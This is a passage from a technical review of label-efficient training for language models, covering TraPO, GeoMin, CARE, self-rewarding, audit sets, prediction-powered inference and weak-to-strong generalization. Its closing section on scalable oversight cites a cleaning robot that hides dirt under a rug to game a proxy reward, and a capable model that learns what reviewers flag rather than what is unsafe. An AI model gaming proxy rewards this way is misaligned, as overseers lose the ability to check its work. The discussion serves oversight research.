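1. In each epoch, the model answers every question eight times. The question's pass rate is the share of attempts that match the verified answer or, if there is none, the majority answer.
2. For the first few epochs, the model trains only on verified questions, while the program records pass rates for all of them.
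3. The program averages the pass-rate curves of the verified questions and measures how similar each unlabelled question's curve is to this average.
4. It selects the most similar 10% of the unlabelled questions, plus any others above a similarity threshold.
5. The model trains on the verified and selected questions together. The curves of the selected questions join the reference set, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.

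The idea is that if the model is learning to solve an unlabelled question properly, its pass rate should rise in the way it does on verified questions. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Verified questions | Unlabelled questions | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No training | 19.0% |
| 0 | 45,000 | Majority vote | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | RLVR | 39.4% |
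| 1,000 | 3,000 | Plain mixing | 39.2–40.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 | 0 | RLVR | 43.1% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 | 0 | RLVR | 45.5% |

The range for plain mixing covers majority voting and three rewards based on the model's confidence. None of them did much better than training on the 1,000 verified questions alone.

TraPO with 4,000 verified answers matched RLVR with 45,000, but training on the 4,000 verified answers alone came within 2.4 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that training for more epochs on a small set may also help, so the comparison may not reflect only the difference in labels. They write in their abstract that TraPO beat the fully supervised model on every benchmark, but in their results it was slightly behind on two of the six.

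### Selecting self-labels matters more than diluting them

Dropping doubtful self-labels also raises the trust weight. If TraPO keeps 900 of the 3,000 unlabelled questions, the trust weight rises from 0.25 to 0.53. A comparison with random selection separates the two effects, because both methods then have the same trust weight:

| Share of unlabelled questions kept | Random selection | TraPO's selection |
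|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| 30% | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| 50% | 37.9% | 40.1% |
| 70% | 38.4% | 39.8% |
| 100% | 39.2% | 39.2% |

At 30%, selecting by similarity added 2.1 points with the trust weight unchanged. Selecting the questions the model was most confident about scored 40.2% or 40.5%, depending on the measure of confidence. The verified answers therefore helped little as part of the training mix and more as a test of which self-labels to use.

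A second experiment combined 1,000 verified mathematics questions with 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects. Plain mixing scored between 35.2% and 38.6% in mathematics, below the 39.4% from training on the verified questions alone, while TraPO scored 41.0%. On three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, TraPO averaged 56.9%, close to the 57.8% from training on 2,000 verified questions.

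TraPO's gain from unlabelled questions depends on its similarity threshold. At 0.5 it scored 42.6%, but at 0.1 and 0.7 it scored 39.4% and 39.6%, about the same as with no unlabelled questions. A team with few verified answers would have little data for finding the right threshold.

The published formula for similarity also seems too lenient. It uses the cosine of the angle between two pass-rate curves, which is high for almost any pair because pass rates are never negative. A curve that rises from 0.3 through 0.5 to 0.7 and one that falls from 0.7 through 0.5 to 0.3 have a similarity of 0.81. A threshold of 0.5 would accept nearly every question, which doesn't fit the large effect of the settings. The program may compute similarity more strictly.

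Another weakness is that the reference set can drift. Once 900 self-labelled questions have joined 1,000 verified ones, they supply almost half of the average curve. On some of these questions, the model might become steadily more confident in a shared mistake, and its curve would then rise like those of the verified questions. Once such questions are in the reference set, similar mistakes become easier to accept. The published algorithm adds curves to the set but never removes them, much as NELL never removed an accepted fact.

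### Comparing the model's internal states

*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reference tied to verified answers. The method uses hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes as it processes text. It scales the hidden state at the last word of each attempt to length one, so that only its direction remains.

For the first 100 training steps, GeoMin uses only verified questions. It fits one distribution to the directions of correct attempts and another to those of incorrect ones. Each is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a kind of bell curve for directions, in which the density at direction z is proportional to

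exp(κ · μ·z)

where μ is the average direction and κ measures how tightly the attempts cluster around it. Questions whose correct and incorrect attempts overlap get three times the usual push, which helps to separate the two groups.

For the next 300 steps, GeoMin adds unlabelled questions. A majority answer scores highly if the attempts that gave it resemble correct attempts and the other attempts resemble incorrect ones. A statistical model divides the scores into a high and a low group, and training uses the questions that probably belong to the high group. The distributions of correct and incorrect attempts keep changing as the model learns, but only verified attempts update them.

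With Qwen3-8B-Base and 10% of the questions verified, GeoMin averaged 47.9% on the same six benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for TraPO and 43.2% for plain mixing with majority votes. RLVR with every question verified averaged 46.7%. With 1% verified, GeoMin averaged 44.2%. GeoMin's selected self-labels were 90% correct and included 89% of the reliable ones, compared with 82% and 12% for TraPO.

GeoMin's lead over TraPO came mostly from how it trained on the verified questions, and only partly from better selection. Without the second stage, the only stage that uses self-labels, its score fell by 1.7 points to 46.2%, still well above TraPO's.

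TraPO also did worse in this comparison than in its original tests. It scored 0.6 points higher than plain mixing on Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.7 points lower on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The same research group developed both methods, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Another option is to train a separate verifier using the verified answers. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026), a model first solves questions with known answers. A small verifier learns from these attempts to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, then selects solutions to unlabelled questions for further training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) focuses instead on choosing which questions people should answer.

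### Checking claims against documents

In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) applied mixed rewards outside mathematics. Their model receives a claim and a document, asks and answers a series of smaller questions, then decides whether the document supports or refutes the claim. Training adds up seven rewards. Four of them, including a penalty for repetitive questions, do not require the correct verdict.

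The other three rewards normally use the correct verdict. For unlabelled claims, the researchers drop the first, which rewards a correct final verdict. They replace the second with a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's eight verdicts, and the third with a reward for questions whose removal would change the verdict.

| Method | Nine familiar benchmarks | Two unfamiliar benchmarks |
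|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, simple prompt | 83.7% | 63.7% |
| Untrained model, asked to reason step by step | 83.3% | 68.5% |
| Training with 10% of verdicts | 84.6% | 69.7% |
| Training with all verdicts | 86.3% | 69.8% |

The small gap between the last two rows is weak evidence of the labels' value, because the untrained model already scored close to both. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, scores fell to 67.0% with 30% of the verdicts, 65.0% with 50% and 65.4% with 70%, then recovered with all of them. Roy Dipta and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of reward interfered with each other, but each score comes from a single run.

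The 10% run also had help from other sources. Qwen3-32B, a model more than four times as large, judged the questions and answers for several of the rewards. The researchers had used the correct verdicts of all the claims to choose and balance the training set. The experiment shows that training can work with few verdicts in the reward, which is a weaker result than showing that it can work with few verdicts overall.

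### When nobody can check the answer

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no single correct answer to compare or vote on. Developers then ask people which of two replies is better and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score s, and the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

A reward model that labels new pairs itself runs the same risk of confirmation bias as a classifier. *GRAM-R²* (2025) starts with human preferences and written reasons for them, then has the reward model label new pairs in successive batches. It describes the spread of errors from these labels as a main difficulty.

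In *self-rewarding* training, one language model both writes the replies and judges them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several variants. One also trains the model's judging, using a further judge to compare its judgements. Another creates a good and a bad reply to each instruction, so the intended verdict is known, and trains the judge on reasoning that reaches that verdict. These methods need fewer human preferences, but many still rely on human-written instructions, human-designed judging formats or an initial round of supervised training.

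If human labels enter only in that first round, their trust weight is zero from then on. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simple version in which the reward for a reply is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. Suppose each round maximises this reward minus β times a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its previous version. The new probability of a reply is then proportional to

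p^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, each round is equivalent to sharpening at a temperature of 0.5, and the effect compounds. If three replies start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these become 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001 after two rounds. This helps if the most likely reply is usually the best, but nothing in the later rounds tests whether it is.

The quality of labels produced inside such a loop can also change from round to round. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge without human preferences, using two kinds of automatically labelled pair. One kind assumes that a reply is better if the model produced it by breaking the problem into parts. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the replies and agreed with only 21% of these labels in the first round and fewer than half in each of the first three. The other kind was more reliable early on but became less reliable as the questions got harder. The judge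 still improved on a separate benchmark for reward models. The outside model may share some of the judge's preferences, since it is also a language model.

Preference errors are also more likely than arithmetic errors to be biased in the same direction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models overvalue superficial features such as length, and linked these biases to the models' training data. A judge that favours long replies repeats the same mistake across pairs, so a larger batch will not cancel it. This matches the finding in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that rewards from a learned reward model gave a worse training direction than majority votes did.

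If the bias comes from the human labels, giving them more weight will preserve it. The human labels can also become less relevant during training, because people compared replies from an early version of the model. According to the survey, a fixed set of feedback may cover later versions' replies poorly.

### Beyond mathematics and Qwen

The best evidence for using verified answers to select self-labels comes from mathematics, where a program can compare final answers exactly, and mostly from Qwen models with at most eight billion parameters. Majority voting without verified answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 19.0% to 38.2%. This suggests that the model already had much of the ability and needed little new information to use it.

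Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from a different model family, gained much less. After TraPO training on 1,000 verified mathematics questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects, it averaged 20.7% on mathematics, up from 17.1% before training. RLVR with 2,000 verified questions reached 20.2%. On the three general tests, the model scored lower after training with any of the methods, including RLVR. Yang and colleagues recommend TraPO mainly for models that already learn well from the verified questions. GeoMin did better on another Llama model, scoring 51.4% compared with 47.6% for plain mixing, but that model had already been trained on a strong reasoning model's answers.

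Unsupervised training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapsed within tens of steps in the TraPO experiments, but it does not always collapse on this model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, raised the same model's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 18.7% to 26.4% with majority votes alone, and to 28.2% by giving more weight to confident attempts. Their method adapts a model to the questions it faces at test time, which may explain part of the difference.

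Some early evidence comes from business uses. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines TraPO, GeoMin and several other methods in one system. With a budget of 500 human labels, selecting reliable self-labels improved a company's "credit-assignment" score by up to 14 points. The system can also propose corrections to existing labels. It saves accepted changes in a new version of the dataset, with a list of the changes for people to review.

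Unstable training may also not be apparent from the final scores. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with majority voting collapsed, yet the reported mathematics score was 19.5%, only 1.2 points below TraPO's. This is probably because Yang and colleagues used a validation set to choose the best version of each model, including those trained without labels. A team without a validation set might have kept a collapsed model.

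## Measuring drift with held-back human labels, and choosing what humans label next

A team can recognise a failing loop only by comparing the model's answers with correct answers it hasn't trained on. Accuracy on the seeds is no substitute, because a network can memorise them, as Lee's did.

Agreement between successive versions of the model is no better. Suppose the model changes its label on 2% of the photographs in each round, always from right to wrong. Each version then agrees with the previous one on 98% of photographs, while accuracy falls from 90% to 70% in ten rounds. The tenth version agrees with the original on only 80%, which shows that the labels have changed but not whether they have improved. Once the model stops changing its labels, successive versions agree on every photograph, including those labeled wrongly.

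In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, researchers trained language models on labels chosen by the models' own majority votes, and used the known answers only to check those labels. The models improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The accuracy of the self-labels was already falling before the sharp decline, but only the correct answers could reveal this warning. Performance stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong self-labels from training.

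### What an audit set can detect

An *audit set* is a collection of human labels that the team keeps out of training and uses only to measure errors. If the model is wrong on a share p of all items, and the team audits n of them at random, the measured error rate has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 labels and a 10% error rate, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 6% to 14%. The audit would have less than a one-in-five chance of flagging a rise to 12%. For an 80% chance, the error rate would have to reach about 16%. If errors grew as fast as NELL's, by three-quarters of a point per round, reaching that rate would take eight or nine rounds.

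Detecting the rise from 10% to 12% with 80% probability, and a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes many more labels:

| Comparison | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| New sample against a known earlier rate of 10% | about 1,900 |
| Separate samples before and after the rise | about 3,800 in each |
| The same items before and after the rise | about 800 |

The last row assumes that the model becomes wrong on 3% of the items and right on another 1%. Reusing the same items takes fewer labels because only the items on which the model changed affect the comparison. People also label them only once.

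Even a good overall estimate can miss a problem in a small group. If photographs of foxes in snow make up 1% of the collection, a random audit of 200 photographs will contain two of them on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none.

### Splitting the label budget

Each label held back for the audit is unavailable for training, at least at first. A team with only 100 human labels could hold back 50, but the standard error at a 10% error rate would be 4.2 points, so the audit would catch only gross failures. With a larger budget, it makes sense to decide how large a rise in error would make the team stop the loop or change the trust weight, reserve enough labels to detect that rise, and train on the rest. For example, a team with 2,000 labels could use 800 for the audit and 1,200 as seeds.

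Held-back labels can be used for training later. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) update a model while they collect labels, but they compare each label with the prediction of a version that hasn't yet trained on it. A self-training loop can do the same. For example, if the team labels 200 randomly chosen examples per round, it can use each batch to audit the current model and then add the batch to the seed labels.

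No single batch would reveal a small rise in the error rate, but the trend over several batches might. A straight line fitted to ten error rates has a slope with a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point per round. A rise at NELL's rate would be about three times that standard error, so the fit would probably detect it. Training would also use all 2,000 labels eventually, although the last batch would arrive only after the tenth round.

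### Prediction-powered inference

The model's labels can make an audit more precise, even though they are the labels in doubt. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop the estimator that the doubly robust loss applies to training. It corrects the model's average prediction by its average gap from the human labels:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(x) − (1/n) · Σ (f(x) − y)

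The first sum covers the N unlabelled items and the second covers the n human-labelled ones. Here f(x) is the model's prediction and y is the human label.

Suppose the model labels 46% of 10,000 photographs "cat". On 200 randomly chosen audit photographs, it labels 47% "cat" and humans label 40% "cat". The gap is 7 points, so the estimated share of cats is 46 − 7 = 39%. The standard error is

√(variance of (f − y)/n + variance of f/N)

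If the model and the humans disagree on 20 of the 200 photographs, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 43%. The human labels alone would give an interval of 33% to 47%, which is too wide to rule out the model's estimate of 46%.

As with the doubly robust loss, the correction does more harm than good when the model predicts poorly. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a parameter λ that sets how much the model's labels count:

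estimate = (human average) + λ · (model's average on all items − model's average on audited items)

At λ = 0 only the human labels count, and λ = 1 gives the original method. For an average, the best value is

λ = Cov(y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(f))

The team can estimate this from the data. If human and model labels are equally variable, 200 audit labels and 10,000 self-labels are together worth the following numbers of human labels:

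| Correlation between human and model labels | Worth at λ = 1 | Best λ | Worth at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 141 | 0.29 | 219 |
| 0.6 | 244 | 0.59 | 309 |
| 0.9 | 909 | 0.88 | 971 |

With large samples, the tuned estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning studies of this kind.

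Prediction-powered inference can also estimate the model's error rate. The human label then records whether the model was wrong, and the prediction is the model's own estimate of the chance that it was wrong, such as one minus its confidence. The gain will probably be small for a model that is confidently wrong, because its confidence has little correlation with its errors. The method is therefore more useful for tracking the share of cats than for estimating how often the model is wrong.

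None of this requires the model to be accurate. The most important assumption is that the audited items are a random sample of the items the team wants to judge, or that the team knows each item's selection probability and corrects for it. If the sample favours easy items, as the daylight seeds did, the interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value. The audit set can also go out of date if the loop later labels a different kind of photograph. The model must not have trained on the audit labels, and those labels must be correct, which is harder to ensure on tasks that people cannot judge reliably.

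### How an audit set wears out

An audit set can lose its value even if the model never trains on it. Suppose the team tries 20 trust weights, thresholds or stopping points and keeps the one with the lowest error on 200 audit labels. If all 20 models have a true error rate of 10% and their measured errors are independent, the chosen model's measured error will be about 6%. With 200 models, the lowest measured error will be under 5%. The effect is weaker for real models from one loop because they make many of the same errors. But even with a correlation of 0.8 between their measured errors, the lowest of 20 would still be about 8%, enough to hide a two-point rise in error.

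In a self-training loop, these choices gradually fit the system to the audit set. The model trained with the best-scoring setting produces the next self-labels, and the team then uses the same audit set to tune the next model.

*Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) considers an extreme version of this, in which a program searches every possible labelling of the unlabelled data for the one whose trained model has the lowest error on a small trusted set. The main argument is about computing time, since n items with two possible labels have 2ⁿ labellings. Makrehchi also calls the search "fragile and easily biased" without further structure or prior knowledge. Unlimited computing power wouldn't solve this second problem, because many labellings could produce a model that fits a hundred trusted labels perfectly and fails elsewhere.

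The most direct remedy is to choose settings with one set of human labels and measure the result with another. The second set stays reliable much longer if the team checks it only at fixed intervals and doesn't tune in response. Using a stricter test, which divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among all the comparisons planned in advance, also helps. For 20 comparisons, this widens the margin on 200 labels from 4.2 to 6.4 points. The wider margin doesn't account for settings the team chose after seeing earlier results.

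Otherwise the team needs fresh labels. It could replace the oldest fifth of the audit set each round, so that no item stays for more than five rounds, and move the retired labels into training. The remaining items still allow a paired comparison with the previous round.

### Where to put the next labels

Random selection gives the simplest audit, but most of the labels go to items the model already gets right (nine out of ten at a 10% error rate). Many methods therefore ask people to label the items the model is least sure about.

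For two classes, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as

u = 2 · min(p, 1 − p)

where p is the model's probability for one of the classes. They select items with probability proportional to u. An item at p = 0.5 is then 50 times as likely to get a human label as one at p = 0.99. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each observed gap by the item's selection probability, so an item with a 2% chance of selection stands for 50 items. In their experiments, this could save over 80% of the labels that a conventional estimate needs.

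Selecting only uncertain items removes that protection, because confident items then have no chance of being selected. Suppose the model is unsure about 2,000 of 10,000 photographs and wrong on 25% of those, and confident about the other 8,000 and wrong on 5%. It makes 500 errors on the uncertain photographs and 400 on the confident ones, for an overall error rate of 9%. Auditing only the uncertain photographs would give an error rate of 25% and miss all 400 confident errors. Those errors do the most damage in self-training, because a confidence threshold lets them through as self-labels.

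A random share repairs this. With 400 human labels, the team could place 200 at random over the whole collection and 200 on uncertain photographs:

| Group | Photographs | Human labels | Errors found | Each label stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 2,000 | 240 | 60 | 8.3 | 500 |
| Confident | 8,000 | 160 | 8 | 50 | 400 |

The weighted total is 900 errors, or 9%, as it should be. The standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.4 for 400 random labels. The estimate is slightly less precise, but the team finds 68 errors to correct instead of 36.

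Zrnic and Candès use the same half-and-half mixture by default when they update the model during collection. They warn that the estimate becomes very noisy if an item with a large error has a selection probability close to zero. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) adjust the mixture to the quality of the uncertainty scores, so that the result is never worse than with random selection.

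But a random share doesn't guarantee an accurate audit when errors are rare. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the fraud rate among 142,404 transactions, 223 of which were fraudulent. Their starting model gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled, the 95% confidence intervals from three model-guided methods contained the true rate in only 63% to 82% of runs, compared with 92% for random selection.

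All three methods reserved half of the selection probability for random choice. At that budget, the random half would include an average of only about 0.5 hidden frauds out of 39. The researchers suspect that runs with none of these frauds underestimated both the amount of fraud and the uncertainty in their estimates.

On seven other datasets the intervals were reliable, but selecting by uncertainty and updating the model after each human label gave more precise estimates than random sampling on only five. On the other two, the estimates were considerably less precise. This was partly due to the updating. On three datasets, the first update tended to make the model's predictions worse, and freezing the model improved the estimates.

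Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to what humans should label when the aim is training rather than measurement. Wen and colleagues report that some earlier attempts to combine standard methods of choosing examples to label with semi-supervised learning did worse than random selection. Their method chooses all the examples for humans to label before semi-supervised training starts, using features learnt without labels, so that the first self-labels will be as accurate as possible. The full method beat its baseline by an average of 7% on four datasets, though this gain also includes the benefit of better starting self-labels.

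To find confident errors, the team needs a signal other than the model's confidence. Zrnic and Candès show that the ideal rule selects items in proportion to the expected size of the model's error. When the labels are numbers rather than classes, they train a second model to predict that error, preferably on data that the first model wasn't trained on. A similar error predictor for photographs might learn to predict larger errors when there is snow, even when the classifier's confidence is high.

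### Choosing which answers to verify in RLVR

*When Self-Belief Misleads* applies this idea to language models that train on a mixture of verified answers and majority votes. To measure the harm from a wrong vote, it calculates how strongly training would encourage or discourage each of the model's attempts, first using the correct answer and then using the majority answer. The distance between the two resulting lists of values is the *corrective advantage gap*.

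Suppose five of eight attempts give the same answer. If that answer is right, the gap is zero. If it is wrong and the other three attempts are right, the two lists are exact opposites and the gap is 5.7, the largest possible. If all eight are wrong, the correct answer produces no push and the gap is 2.8. A verified answer is therefore most valuable when the model can solve the question but a wrong answer wins the vote.

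Nobody can compute the gap before paying for the correct answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it:

1. The model answers each question eight times. A small classifier uses its hidden states, the lengths of its answers and the split of the vote to estimate the chance that the majority is right.
2. CARE keeps the self-labels it rates most reliable, which cover 10% of the questions for the smallest model and 25% for the others, and multiplies their pushes by that estimated chance.
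3. Among the remaining questions, a second classifier predicts the gap. CARE obtains correct answers for those with the largest predicted gaps, up to a budget of 20% of all questions.
4. It drops the rest from training, and uses the new answers to train both the language model and the classifiers.

These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3, each trained on about 17,000 questions:

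| Source of training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% verified, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% verified, most divided votes | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% verified, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All verified | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Verifying the questions with the most divided votes was little better than verifying random ones, and sometimes worse. This fits the worry about confident errors, since a wrong answer that won all eight votes would stay in the training data. On the smallest model, CARE matched full verification with 40% of the answers.

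The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing questions well. The other methods that used verified answers for 20% of the questions trained on majority votes for the remaining 80%, while CARE dropped 55% of the questions for the two larger models. If all questions count equally, dropping that many raises the trust weight from 0.20 to at least 0.44. When the researchers dropped all the self-labels from the other methods, those methods improved consistently, though CARE still beat most of them. Removing bad self-labels therefore explains part of CARE's lead, much as careful selection did for TraPO.

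The researchers also define success as the score of the best version saved during a run. Finding that version requires correct answers beyond the 20% budget, and a run that later collapses can still score well.

CARE's verified answers would make a poor audit set, because the method picks questions where it predicts the majority is wrong. They also come only from questions that the first classifier marked as untrusted. If that classifier wrongly marks a type of question as trusted, no new answer will correct it. Using a tenth of the budget for random questions, including trusted ones, would provide that feedback. If the team recorded the selection probabilities and used each answer for testing before training on it, those answers could also serve as a small audit.

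## Whether oversight of stronger models stays on target

Research on supervising advanced AI started from much the same problem as self-training, with a few trusted judgements and many unchecked cases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls this problem "scalable oversight" and gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot's real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every attempt, so the robot learns mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. The paper frames this partly as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the robot sees its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts but is still judged on all of them.

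One proposed method trains a second model to predict the reward, then uses its predictions for attempts that have no true reward. The predictions get a lower weight because they are less certain. The true rewards act as seeds and the predictions as self-labels, so each seed counts for more than each self-label, which is a per-label ratio above 1. Easily measured signals help only while they track the true reward. If a cleaning robot sweeps dirt under the rug, less dirt is visible but a detailed inspection would go badly, so occasional true rewards based on such inspections discourage the trick.

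This framing assumes that people could find the true reward if they spent enough time. When a model is more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to settle some cases however long they look, such as whether a million lines of complicated code are safe to run. Oversight stays *on target* if the model does what its overseers would want both on the seeds and on cases they cannot check.

Matching every seed label does not ensure that oversight of stronger models stays on target. Suppose people label short programs as safe or unsafe, and two models reproduce all the labels. One has learnt to recognise unsafe code, and the other code that a reviewer would call unsafe. They differ only on long programs. Both models have the same loss on the seeds, so the seeds don't favour the first model at any trust weight. Raising the weight only shrinks the self-label part of the loss, where the two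 could differ.

### When people can label only the easy cases

A model trained on cases people can check may also do well on harder ones, which is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe earlier results as mixed in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found that reward models could generalise from easy to hard cases, but language models fine-tuned on easy data did not necessarily do so.

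Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty more finely. For each of six benchmarks they collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models and fitted the Rasch model from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

A model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. Researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin and tested them on the others. Training helped most in neighbouring bins and less as the gap in difficulty grew. Across large gaps, it sometimes made models worse.

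They also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones models find hard. The strongest correlation between a human measure of difficulty and difficulty for the models was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics benchmark. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 in another mathematics benchmark and −0.08 in the first. A team that labels what people find easy therefore doesn't know how far its seeds are from the cases it cares about. This could also help the team, since some questions that people label easily may be hard for the model.

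The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small graph problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved performance on the larger problems, and reinforcement learning with GRPO did best. Accuracy still fell as the problems grew. In all these studies somebody knew the right answers to the hard questions, so none of them tested questions beyond human ability.

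### When the labels are systematically wrong

Even on cases that people do label, a stronger model may know better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then let it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model on those weak labels.
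3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out what it could have achieved.

The *performance gap recovered* is

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its weak labels scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels scores 90%, then training on the weak labels has recovered half the gap. The weak labels here act as seeds with a trust weight of 1. A student that reproduced them perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

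Students almost always beat their supervisors, probably because the larger model already represents the task well internally and the labels mostly indicate which task to do. But the gains varied greatly. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none. Students usually recovered about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer, the closest of the three settings to real human oversight.

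To improve on this, Burns and colleagues added an *auxiliary confidence loss*, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the supervisor. A simplified version resembles Reed and colleagues' mixed labels. Suppose the supervisor labels a photograph of a fox "cat", while the student gives "fox" a probability of 0.7. The training target gives weight *a* to the student's top prediction and the remaining weight to the supervisor's label. With *a* = 0, training pushes the score for "fox" down by 0.7. With *a* = 0.75, it pushes the score up by 0.05, and the student settles at a probability of 0.75 for "fox". If *a* is below one half, the probability of "fox" drops below one half too, and the student's top prediction becomes "cat", so the whole target then goes to the wrong label.

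The student can keep its correct answer here only if the supervisor's label has a trust weight below 0.5. This deliberately uses the mechanism behind confirmation bias, which makes sense when the student is right more often than the supervisor in the cases where they disagree. The experiments fit this. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

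Giving more weight to the human labels increases the error when they are more biased than the model's own. Suppose human labels overstate the share of safe programs by 20 percentage points and the model's labels overstate it by 5. With many labels of each kind and a weight of w on the human ones, the combined estimate is too high by 0.2w + 0.05(1 − w), which is 5 points at w = 0, 12.5 at w = 0.5 and 20 at w = 1. Over many rounds of self-training, the estimate takes on the full bias of the human labels even if their weight is small.

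An audit set with the same bias would hide the problem. If people mislabel 20% of programs, a student that is always right disagrees with them on 20%, while one that copies their errors never disagrees, so the audit ranks the copier first. Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. On language tasks, using correct labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop training recovered about 10 percentage points more of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory, that the student should not train too long on weak labels, and adds that the supervisor needs to be well calibrated.

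Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because they learn from human text, while the students in these experiments had no such practice at imitating small models. The students had probably also seen many of the tasks in their original training data, which would make the right answers easier to draw out.

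### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In those experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had learnt from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, removed this advantage by training a weak model on ordinary photographs and having it label photographs with 19 kinds of artificial corruption. They compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the strong student was less accurate than its weak supervisor. In such cases, fully trusting the labels wastes abilities the stronger model already had.

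The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much to trust each one. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. Training then alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the supervisors' weights so that their combined label matches the student's predictions. RAVEN usually gave the most accurate supervisor the highest weight, and it beat the best alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. But it learns the weights from agreement rather than from correct labels, so if all the supervisors make the same mistake, the student learns it in the first stage as if it were correct.

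### A few good labels or many poor ones

Often the choice is not between weak labels and none. A company could pay an expert to spend a day on one program, or pay for quick opinions on many. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this trade-off using an invented currency in which a correct label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. A small model produced the weak labels. A larger one, Llama-3 8B, trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. These are the best results for each budget, averaged over three language tasks:

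| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each. The weak labels bring the model close to the right task, and the correct ones then fix errors that more weak labels would repeat. Burns and colleagues had found something similar. When they used correct labels to train a simple classifier on a model's internal representations, it scored 72% on average. The classifier scored 78% if they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels scored 82%.

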